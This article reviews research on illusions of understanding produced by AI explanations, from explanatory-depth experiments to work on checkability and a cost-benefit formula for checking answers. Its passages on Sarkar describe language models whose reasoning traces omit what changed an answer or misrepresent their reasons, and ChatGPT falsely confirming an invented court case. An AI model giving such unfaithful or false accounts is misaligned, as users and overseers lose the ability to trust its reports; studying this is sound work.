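# Illusions of understanding produced by AI-supplied explanations

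## Understanding, the feeling of understanding and how the gap is measured

An illusion of understanding is a feeling of understanding that exceeds a person's ability to explain something, predict its behaviour, use it or spot mistakes about it. Psychologists have studied such illusions for more than two decades, often with everyday objects like zippers and can openers. AI chatbots make the subject more important because they will explain almost anything in clear prose within seconds, whether or not the explanation is right. Some researchers think these explanations tend to leave people falsely confident, while others think they help as long as readers can check them. Comprehension requirements are also disputed. These are laws, rules or policies that require someone to understand an AI system or its output before relying on it or approving it. Supporters see them as necessary, while critics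 expect nominal compliance, where an organisation follows the wording of the rule but nobody gains the intended understanding. All of these disputes depend on distinguishing understanding from the feeling of it.

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot how a quartz watch keeps time. The chatbot replies that a battery makes a sliver of quartz vibrate 32,768 times a second, that a circuit doubles this rate fifteen times to produce one pulse per second, and that each pulse drives a small motor that moves the second hand. The reader follows every sentence and rates their understanding of quartz watches at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the explanation contains a planted error. The circuit in a real watch halves the rate fifteen times to get from 32,768 to 1, whereas doubling would increase it.

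This invented case illustrates most of the main terms. The feeling of understanding is a reader's own sense that they grasp something, measured here by the rating of 6. Tested understanding is what they can do with the material. This reader failed the only test they faced, which was noticing an error, but one missed error is weak evidence because they may have been skimming. Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text, whether or not it is true. The text was highly fluent, and its false sentence was as easy to read as the true ones. Checkability is how easily a given reader can use an explanation to find out whether the answer is right. It was high here because a minute with a calculator would have exposed the doubling. A reader who then accepts a wrong answer from an AI system shows overreliance.

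Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is an ability, not an experience. Someone who understands a watch can correctly infer things about it, including what would happen if some part of it were different. A feeling of understanding usually accompanies this ability, but each can occur without the other, which is why the 6 is treated as separate from understanding and not as a rough measure of it. Following the psychologist Frank Keil, Ylikoski considers the feeling useful because people use it to judge when they know enough to stop looking. A false feeling of understanding therefore does harm, since the watch reader, at 6 out of 7, has no reason to reach for the calculator.

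Illusions of understanding predate chatbots. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experimental study of online teaching videos, lists several reasons why viewers might overestimate what they have learned. One is that people who understand the observable part of a phenomenon tend to assume they also understand its underlying mechanism.

The watch explanation is about a subject, but AI systems also explain their own workings, and checking those explanations takes different facts. A bank's software might turn down a loan and display a chart of the factors that weighed most in the decision. A reader can check the watch explanation with facts about watches, but checking the chart requires facts about the software, such as whether it would have approved the same applicant with a higher income. A chatbot's description of a watch can be accurate and still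 give no evidence of how the chatbot arrived at it. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse in a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, because the trace reads as an argument about the subject and a reader may take it for a record of how the system worked.

### Rozenblit and Keil's procedure

The standard method for exposing this kind of illusion comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. They found that people overestimate how well they can explain how something works until they try, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

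Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale. According to Wilson in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a crossbow to show what explanations rated 1, 4 and 7 would look like. A 7 means something like a perfectly detailed mental blueprint, and a 1 means little more than a vague image, according to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, reports that participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, including can openers and zippers.

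Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding again. They then answered a diagnostic question that required knowing the mechanism. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), this question was how pulling the handle of a manual air pump causes air to enter the chamber. After answering, participants rated themselves once more. They then read a short expert account and used it to rate how much they had known beforehand. Finally, they rated how well they understood the item after reading the account.

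Participants' ratings of their prior knowledge fell strongly with each re-rating, and Ylikoski notes that they were often shocked at their own ignorance. Later studies have also found this drop, though it can be modest. In a simplified rerun with 240 people, the average rating for the device people explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* found the same kind of drop for political policies, with a much larger sample than earlier studies.

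The final rating matters most for research on chatbots because it is the only point in the procedure that resembles reading an AI-supplied explanation. Participants have just read a competent text and report how well they now understand. They do not then explain the pump a second time or answer a new diagnostic question, so the procedure can detect illusions they already had but not one created by a good explanation. Experiments with chatbots have to add a test after the final rating.

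Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge and found no illusion for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and a much weaker one for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as film plots. This was their main reason for arguing that the illusion was not just general overconfidence. Keil offered several explanations for why it is stronger for mechanisms. People can work out a good deal about a zipper by looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they already have. They know what a part does, such as that brakes stop a car, and mistake this for knowing how the brake lines and pads work. They have little idea what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't test themselves against one. They also rarely give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. Few of these explanations apply to capitals, because people can easily tell whether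 they remember the name, and people cook pasta often enough to know whether they can.

Several of these conditions seem to hold for someone reading a chatbot's answer. A reader with the text still open on the screen is in much the same position as the person looking at the zipper. There is also evidence that merely knowing where to find an explanation raises people's ratings. In an experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, cited by Wilson, people rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena more highly when they heard that scientists understood the phenomena and that the knowledge was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the point to search engines and AI, and predicts that illusions will grow as access to outside information becomes more seamless.

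A less flattering explanation of the 2002 result is that participants misread the question. The original instructions told them to rate how well they understood each item, and someone who knows what a zipper is for might fairly answer 5. They learned only later that the experimenters wanted the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 undergraduates, who explained a zipper and an air pump. Some made their first rating under the original instructions, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical workings. The more exact wording shrank the drop in ratings after explaining by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and for the air pump it removed the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes the related point that someone who asks in English how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves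 work.

This means the size of the drop depends heavily on the wording of the first question. The illusion is still real, because confusing what a thing does with how it does it is a mistake, and an easy one to make with a chatbot's answer too.

### Ratings also fall when people explain something else

The usual interpretation of the drop is that writing an explanation shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that thing. If so, failing to explain zippers should not change how well they think they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* with participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated their understanding of six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used only devices. The third also included natural phenomena and political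 and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

The second and third experiments added a control group. Before giving their second ratings, its members retyped a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The paragraph appeared as an image, so they could not copy and paste it.

| Experiment | What was re-rated | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
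| 1 (240 people) | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| | The five other items | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 (327 people) | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| | The five other items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| | All six items, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| | The five other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
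| | All six items, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell for things that people had not explained, and they fell a little even for people who had only copied out a description of a room. After subtracting the copying group's drop, the remaining drop in the third experiment was 0.06 of a point for the item people explained and 0.27 for the items they did not. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied a lot from item to item. Still, these numbers show little sign of an effect specific to the topic explained.

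The experiments also bear on the complaint about wording. In the second and third, people were instructed to consider, when giving their first rating, whether they could state a complete causal chain from start to finish. First ratings for the same six devices averaged about 3.5 under these instructions, compared with 3.99 in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the samples were separate, but the difference is at least as large as most of the drops in the table. Ratings still fell after the explanation, by almost as much as in the first experiment. Misreading the question therefore probably explains some of the high first ratings, but not all of the fall.

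The third experiment gives some evidence that participants weren't simply giving the lower ratings they thought the researchers wanted. People who explained speedometers rated their knowledge of speedometers higher than before and their knowledge of everything else lower, and the same happened with snow. A simple wish to please would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Dropout is a more serious problem. Fewer people finished in the explaining groups than in the copying groups (119 against 145 in the third experiment), so those who stayed may have been unusually reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effects were smaller in the experiment with more dropout, whereas if dropout explained them, they should have been larger.

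Some psychologists suspect that lower second ratings reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move closer to the average when people rate again. This could mislead a researcher who selects only the items or people with high first ratings. By itself, it would not lower the average of a whole group, since low ratings should rise as much as high ones fall.

Wilson also criticises the design for putting all six second ratings on one page, which invites people to compare the items with one another. Rozenblit and Keil's participants re-rated each item immediately after explaining it. But Wilson's own experiment makes this objection much weaker, because people explained six of twelve devices and their ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones.

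These findings could mean that people hold many separate illusions and that one failure makes them doubt all of them. Or the illusion of explanatory depth may have been general overconfidence all along, in which case no kind of knowledge should be immune. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a later thesis supervised by two of Meyers's co-authors, tested whether some kinds are immune and found mixed results. The illusion appeared for familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result, but not for common procedures. When procedures were among the items in the earlier design, the illusion disappeared entirely, which fits neither explanation well and suggests that the choice of items matters more than previously assumed.

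The thesis also contains the best evidence for a topic-specific effect. ChatGPT scored the quality of people's written explanations. For items that people had explained, ratings dropped more when the explanation fell further short of how well they had thought they understood the item. There was no such link for the other items. In earlier work by Wilson and Marsh, the drop in ratings of devices likewise depended on how complete people judged their own explanation to be and how many causal links it contained. The thesis concludes that a failed explanation reveals gaps in people's understanding of the topic and also makes them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most other things. It is unclear how long this reduction lasts, since Wilson found that part of it remained a week later, even for devices that participants had not seen before.

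This seriously complicates studies that use the drop as their measure. Suppose the watch reader tries to explain quartz watches, does badly, and lowers their rating from 6 to 5. Part of that drop might have happened even if the reader had spent the time copying out a description of a bedroom. Another part may reflect a general loss of confidence unrelated to watches. Only the rest comes from discovering that they did not understand this explanation, and a study with only before and after ratings cannot isolate it. Such a study also needs a group that rates twice without explaining, and preferably ratings of some unrelated topics. Comparisons between groups that follow the same steps are less affected. If ratings fall further among people who read a chatbot's account than among people who read an encyclopedia entry, the repeated question cannot be the reason, because both groups answered it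 twice. However, a group that starts higher also has further to fall.

Even a well-controlled drop in self-rated understanding only compares one feeling with another, less confident one. An illusion of understanding, as defined above, is a gap between feeling and performance, so measuring it also requires a performance score. But a rating of 6 out of 7 and a test score of 60% are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Researchers can get around this by asking people to predict their own test score, or by checking whether an explanation raises a group's ratings without raising its scores.

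### Four measures

Most of the experiments on AI-supplied explanations use one or more of the following.

- Self-rating. This is the direct measure of the feeling of understanding, and it is cheap. It gives no information about whether the feeling is justified, and it shifts with the wording of the question and with mere repetition. It is most useful for comparing groups that answered the same question at the same point.
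- Unaided explanation. The reader closes the chatbot's text and writes out how the watch works, and a judge scores the steps. This exposes gaps that a rating hides. However, a reader with a good memory can reproduce the chatbot's account, fifteen doublings included, without having thought about it, and someone who could repair the watch may still write a poor paragraph. The result also depends on who does the scoring.
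- Prediction of new cases. What would happen if the crystal vibrated twice as fast and the circuit stayed the same? (The watch would run at double speed.) The chatbot's text does not contain the answer, so repeating it will not help. For explanations of an AI system's own workings, the equivalent is to predict what the system will do with an input the person has not seen. A correct prediction may come from what the person knew already, so researchers need a comparison group that never read the explanation.
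- Error detection. This comes closest to the practical worry, that people will accept a wrong answer because it came with a good explanation. The test has to include correct explanations as well as faulty ones, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every planted error. Separating that reader from one who can really tell right from wrong is a matter of discrimination: how well a person distinguishes right AI answers from wrong ones, apart from how readily they accept answers in general. A missed error may also reflect haste or trust more than a lack of understanding, and errors that experimenters plant may be easier or harder to see than the ones AI systems make on their own.

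## The view that AI explanations tend to produce false understanding

This view began with philosophers who argued, years before chatbots, that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Outside a laboratory, people are rarely tested on the explanations they read, and they stop inquiring when they feel they have understood. Later writers add that AI systems produce this feeling easily, and that even scientists are likely to trust it.

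### Why the feeling is a poor guide

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople accept explanations largely because they feel right, and that false explanations feel right too. The astronomer Ptolemy was so sure that the earth was at the centre of the universe that he saw no point in asking why heavy objects moved towards that centre. The physician Galen was content to explain melancholy by black bile. Copernicus, who was right that the earth goes round the sun, wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives. All three were confident, so they could not have used their confidence to judge which theory was true.

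Trout blames much of this on two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later they asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember their forecasts as better than they had been, and after three to six months 84% of them showed the bias. Explanations also come after the fact, when the outcome already looks inevitable. Trout suggests demonstrating this by telling a colleague the reverse of a real finding, for instance that people are more likely to help someone in trouble when many others are present. The colleague may well explain why this was obvious all along.

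The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment about causes of death in the United States, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers have shown the same bias about their own subjects. Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is mostly a kind of confidence, and that it can be trusted only where people already have an accurate theory.

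Other philosophers thought this went too far. De Regt's *Discussion note* (2004) defends a pragmatic kind of understanding that does matter to knowledge. Ylikoski objects more specifically that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations. The causes-of-death experiment tested knowledge of facts, and critics have argued that the design of such experiments produces some of the overconfidence. Ylikoski relies instead on Rozenblit and Keil, who found an illusion specific to explanations. Their finding looks less secure now, because in later experiments ratings also fell for things people had not explained. But Trout and Ylikoski agree on the point that matters most for AI, which is that people often have the feeling of understanding without the ability.

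Ylikoski argues that scientists are at least as prone to illusions of understanding as anyone else. Rozenblit and Keil's participants eventually read a correct expert account, whereas a scientist working on an open problem has nothing to compare an explanation with. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other fields whose work they cannot judge, so they go by reputation. And someone who has spent years learning the mathematics of an economic theory may mistake understanding the theory for understanding the economy. Ylikoski offers these as hypotheses and admits finding little research that tests them.

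### Messeri and Crockett on AI in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply this worry to AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They reviewed scientists' published hopes for AI and sorted them into four roles. An Oracle would summarise a literature too large for any person to read, and suggest hypotheses. A Surrogate would stand in for data that are expensive to collect, for example by answering surveys in place of human participants. A Quant would analyse datasets too large or complex for people. An Arbiter would review papers and predict which findings other laboratories could reproduce.

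In all four roles, AI is supposed to increase output and reduce human bias, and Messeri and Crockett think this promise encourages scientists to treat the tools as trusted colleagues. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it was hard and when their workload was heavy, all of which are common in research. In other experiments, people preferred explanations that were simple, broad and quantitative, which is also what scientists hope to get from these tools.

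They expect three illusions to follow. The familiar one is the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, a scientist trains a model that predicts some phenomenon with 97% accuracy and concludes that they understand it. But prediction does not require understanding causes. As *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out, drownings rise with ice cream sales because both go up in hot weather. A model could use the sales figures to predict drownings, and someone who mistook this for an explanation might conclude that banning ice cream would prevent them.

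The illusion of exploratory breadth affects a whole field. Scientists who work mainly with AI tools may mistake the hypotheses these tools can test for all possible hypotheses. Similarly, when psychologists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common because they are easy to run on a website, while studies that observe behaviour became less common. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent everyone's, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

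Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives. If AI makes some kinds of research much easier, scientists will do more of them and publish more, while the range of questions and of people asking them shrinks. They warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They say only that some uses of AI will have this effect under some conditions, and they do not oppose AI in research.

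Their article reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence for its claims is uneven. Two decades of psychology research support the first illusion. The narrowing now has some further support from Sourati (2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which concludes that language models reinforce dominant styles of language and reasoning, and that people become more alike as they rely on the same models. However, this does not show that scientists mistake the narrower range for the whole, as they would have to for the narrowing to be an illusion. That would also be hard to show, because the tests of understanding described earlier assess individuals rather than whole fields.

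### Cruz on thinking for oneself

Cruz (2026) argues in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* that understanding requires thinking, that language models cannot think, and that people who hand their thinking to a model will lose practice at it. Cruz concludes that there are no shortcuts to understanding.

The second premise is the weakest. Cruz argues that thought depends on logical consistency, since nobody can combine two contradictory statements into one meaningful idea, while language models routinely contradict themselves without detecting it. That description of language models fits the current leading ones much less well than it fit their predecessors. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, published a few months later, finds substantial functional understanding in limited domains, including multistep reasoning, but also says that the models lack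 the kind of stable internal state that would support human-like understanding.

Cruz's conclusion doesn't require this premise, because understanding depends on whether the reader does any of the work. Isaac Newton could certainly think, but a student who copies out a page of his writing may still understand nothing.

The claim about lost practice has better support, within limits. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think the worry about losing particular skills is well grounded, and they discuss evidence that people's skills may have decayed when AI was available. But they doubt that AI will erode basic cognitive abilities, because these hardly change even when people try to train them. People who practise a cognitive task get better at that task and not at much else. If they are right, a doctor who always asks a chatbot for the diagnosis might become worse at diagnosis without becoming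 worse at thinking in general. Cruz worries about critical thinking, and it is unclear whether that is more like a particular skill or a basic ability.

### Four mechanisms

These writers rely on several ideas about how an explanation might mislead a reader, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Readers can mistake a fluent explanation for a true one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a plausible but false argument that it should be easy to get rid of nuclear waste by launching it on rockets and letting it fall into the sun, because the sun's gravity is enormous. Sending the waste out of the solar system is actually far easier. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and a rocket has to cancel almost all of that speed before its cargo will drop into the sun. The false argument is short and each step leads smoothly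 to the next, so most readers will feel no urge to check it.

Chatbots can produce organised, confident answers on any subject. In interviews for *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, a study of AI in public health, participants worried that such answers would give people an illusion of knowing. Some noted that chatbots' habit of answering in lists makes an answer look complete and ranked by importance. The researchers Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for deferring to an AI system's judgement. According to IE University's *The student brain in the age of generative AI*, this happens especially when the output is fluent and confident. Neither the worries nor the term measures the effect of fluency. To isolate it, an experimenter would have to give people the same explanations in smooth and clumsy versions, some true and some false, and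 see whether the smooth wording made the false ones more believable.

Like Keil, Trout thinks people use the feeling of understanding as a cue to stop looking for an explanation. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot why boys who play violent video games are more aggressive at school, and it replies that the games make violence seem normal. That might be true, but parents who limit gaming may also be better at teaching their children self-control, in which case the games could matter very little. A parent who is satisfied with the chatbot's answer will probably never think of this other explanation.

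*All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* is a reply to the essay by Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil that supplied the nuclear waste example. It argues that science cannot do without illusions, which become a problem only when scientists grow complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding. Trout expects the feeling of understanding to cause exactly this complacency, so the objection is weaker than it seems. AI could bring on that feeling sooner, by giving people a satisfying answer before they begin the search that would have shown them rival accounts.

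**The machine's knowledge feels like one's own.** A student who gets most quiz questions right with an AI assistant may expect to do nearly as well in the exam without it. Messeri and Crockett cite a 2021 study in which students with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge in this way, and several studies in which people who had searched the internet for explanations did the same. Together with Sloman and Rabb's experiment on made-up phenomena, these studies make the third mechanism the best supported of the four. But most of this work predates ChatGPT, and much of it concerns having access to information, so it is weaker evidence about people who read an explanation carefully.

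**The explanation has no link to how the system reached its answer.** This mechanism applies to a system's explanations of its own workings. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) considers what happens when a user asks a language model to explain an answer it has given. The model runs again and predicts more text. An accurate account of how it produced the first answer would have to draw on the training data, the model's internal numerical settings or its internal activity during the first run. If the model cannot access any of these, its explanation cannot report them. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

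In a well-known case, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. He treated this reply as confirmation, but it came from the same source as the case itself and deserved no more trust. Searching either database would have shown him that the case wasn't there.

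Sarkar's argument is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. Reasoning traces are harder to classify because the model writes them before its answer and uses them as input, so they can help determine the answer. Sarkar accepts that asking for an answer and an explanation together may improve the answer, but denies that this makes the explanation a record of the mechanism. These two claims are compatible, since a trace may include steps the model used and still omit a factor that decided the answer.

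Researchers can check a model's reasoning trace for omissions without looking inside the model. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C and its trace gives several good reasons for C but never mentions the professor, the trace has left out what changed the answer. Someone who read only the trace could not tell. The test can expose an omission, but a trace that does mention the professor may still omit other influences.

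The studies that Sarkar cites mostly found that models failed to explain their own output accurately and sometimes systematically misrepresented the reasons for it. One found that models did about as well as LIME, a standard tool for estimating which parts of an input mattered most. These studies all predate models that routinely write long reasoning traces, so they don't establish how faithful today's traces are. They do show that a plausible explanation is not enough evidence that the model worked that way.

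This fourth mechanism can mislead people about the system without misleading them about the subject. Sarkar argues that an explanation of what a formula does is more useful to someone writing spreadsheet formulas with AI than an explanation of the model, and that even an exoplanation can help if it prompts the user to think critically about the output.

### How well the argument holds up

The psychology of illusions alone does not establish this view, which also requires that AI-supplied explanations increase people's feeling of understanding more than their actual understanding, and that people accept wrong answers as a result. No one cited above tests either claim directly. Other researchers have tested them in experiments described below, and those results matter more to this view than the history of astronomy does.

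Some critics object to how this view treats understanding. In *What Understanding Is For*, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding should be judged only by whether it is adequate to its purpose, never by whether it is complete. A driver who knows that pressing the brake stops the car knows enough to drive. Yu (2026) adds that a different kind of understanding need not be shallow. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and Newton needed that description to know what he had to explain. *Scientific Misunderstanding* argues that the term "illusion of understanding" is badly specified.

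These are fair objections to anyone who calls all partial understanding illusory. They are much weaker if an illusion means a gap between what someone feels able to do and what they can do. The driver has an illusion only if they feel able to repair the brakes but can't. Ylikoski had already allowed for this by saying that understanding comes in degrees and that one should always ask which aspects of a thing somebody understands.

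Teachers and textbooks are also fluent and sometimes wrong, and they can leave a class with false confidence. Messeri and Crockett concede that many of the illusions they describe are not unique to AI. Cruz compares language models with pocket calculators to show what is new. Calculators probably made people worse at mental arithmetic, but society as a whole lost little because the rules of arithmetic are exact and anyone can look them up. A language model's sources are hidden, and someone who asks it about a difficult statistical puzzle may get a different answer each time, perhaps with invented evidence that only a specialist would spot.

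Textbooks are a closer comparison, but their errors are more likely to be noticed and reported because thousands of students and teachers read the same page. Often only one person reads a chatbot's answer, and that person asked because they didn't know. Fluency is also a less reliable sign of knowledge than it used to be. A person needed to know something about watches to write a clear page about quartz watches, whereas a language model can write an equally clear page when it is wrong. Still, these are differences of degree, since plenty of people have learned false things from someone who sounded confident.

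A more serious challenge is that models are now usually right. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot a thousand questions and believes every answer. If the chatbot is wrong one time in five, the reader picks up 200 false beliefs. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, they pick up 10. The reader may be equally bad at judging explanations in both cases, but their poor judgment does far less harm in the second.

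Messeri and Crockett write that more sophisticated models will not cure illusions of understanding and may even strengthen them, because people will more readily trust more convincing tools. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett adds that scientists in many fields now build on the same few models, so one error can spread widely. If a million people use the same chatbot, they might all end up with the same false beliefs, and asking a friend would no longer expose them.

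Another possible reply is that people can be right without understanding. By Ylikoski's standard, a reader can believe a perfectly accurate account of a watch without understanding watches. This reply succeeds, but it makes the view less alarming. The worry is now that people will be less able than they think to cope when circumstances change or the chatbot is unavailable, rather than that they will believe false things. How much that matters depends on what they need the knowledge for.

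Trout's position supports this view only in part. Trout holds that an accurate explanation, however opaque, is better than an inaccurate one that makes us feel we understand, and complains that the craving for understanding makes people reluctant to accept truths they can't follow. In one of Trout's examples, hiring and admissions officers who interview applicants without a fixed set of questions predict their performance less well than a simple statistical rule does, and the interviews make their predictions worse. They keep interviewing because they feel that they can read people. By the same reasoning, someone with access to a reliable AI system should often just accept its answer and ignore their own feeling about the explanation. Messeri and Crockett would regard science done this way as a failure, because it would have the answers without the understanding.

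Even so, Messeri and Crockett think the danger may be low when researchers use AI within their own expertise, for instance to write code they could have written themselves given enough time. These researchers can read the code and see whether it is right.

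## The view that explanations help when readers can check them

By 2022, a series of experiments had found that people accept wrong AI answers at least as often with an explanation as without one. Many researchers blamed human psychology, arguing that people avoid effort and that the mere presence of an explanation makes a system seem trustworthy. Others blame the explanations. They argue that people can tell right answers from wrong ones when checking is easy, but that most of the explanations in those experiments took about as much work to check as the task itself.

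### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. In an earlier experiment they discuss, people guessed the calories in a photo of a meal, and the AI explained its own guess by listing the ingredients. To check that explanation, people had to guess the calories in every ingredient, which is no easier than guessing the calories in the whole meal.

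The researchers used mazes to vary how much effort checking took. Each maze had four possible exits, and people had to find the correct one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the mistake. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side. The studies included 731 people, and the second and third reused data from earlier ones.

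| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path or no explanation | Less overreliance with the path in the largest mazes, no clear difference in the others |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | Less overreliance with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the crossed wall was | No overreliance at all when the path changed colour after the wall |
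| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

Most of this fits the theory, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighted paths to help in the medium mazes too, and they didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. The striking result in the third study rests on only 15 people who saw the colour change. Overreliance was about the same with written directions as with no explanation, which suggests that an explanation that is tedious to check does little good, though here it did no harm either.

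The larger limitation is that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, a path that crossed a wall. A New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether an invented court case was real got a false assurance with no such flaw in it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations and a low-stakes task, and that real systems often produce worse explanations.

### What an explanation has to let the reader verify

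Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They tabulated 29 results from earlier studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these results, and in all five the team outperformed both the person and the AI. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three, one of which used law-school logic questions, it did, but so did teams in which the person saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

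The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and someone else might have sorted them differently. The tasks also differed in many other ways. A prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend is harder to verify than a trivia answer, but it is also harder to get right.

The ideal case for this view is a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Finding out whether a map can be coloured with three colours, with no two neighbouring countries alike, can take an enormous search. Once someone produces a coloured map, anyone can check it border by border. A highlighted path through a maze is also easy to check, but a small change to the question can make checking harder. If the task is to say which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit is little help, since the reader still has to find the routes to the other two.

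The same kind of explanation can therefore be useful for one question and useless for another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, which the reader will discover only by reading the whole review.

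Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, and an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and does the rest alone, which raises their accuracy from 80% to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld also think that for a single decision it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. A justification made up afterwards will do, as long as the reader can use it to confirm the answer. Sarkar similarly argues that an explanation of what a spreadsheet formula does can help someone even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it.

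### Both views in one formula

The reasoning behind this view can be put as a formula. It is a reconstruction, and neither Vasconcelos and colleagues nor Fok and Weld write it down. A reader checks an answer when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance of an error, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

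Suppose a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula for someone who thinks it has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. A check would catch a mistake with probability 0.8, and a missed mistake would take 10 minutes to repair later. Checking therefore saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 minutes on average, so a check that takes 2 minutes isn't worth doing. An explanation that goes through the formula piece by piece might cut the check to 1 minute, which makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation is so fluent that it also halves the perceived chance of error, the expected saving drops to 0.8 minutes and the reader skips the check.

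| Situation | p | d | L | Benefit | Cost | Does the reader check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| Explanation that makes checking cheaper | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| The same explanation, if its fluency also halves p | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | No |

In the last row, the spreadsheet formula is just as likely to be wrong as before. The reader saves a minute by not checking but loses 1.6 minutes on average. When checking takes 1 minute, the reader stops checking as soon as p falls below 0.125, so fluency can cause this loss without halving p.

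People who expect AI explanations to produce false understanding worry mostly about p, while those who expect explanations to help think mostly about c and d. Both can be right, because the same explanation can make checking easier and also make it seem less necessary to the reader. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. A two-sided explanation, which also gives the case against the answer, might help by keeping p from falling.

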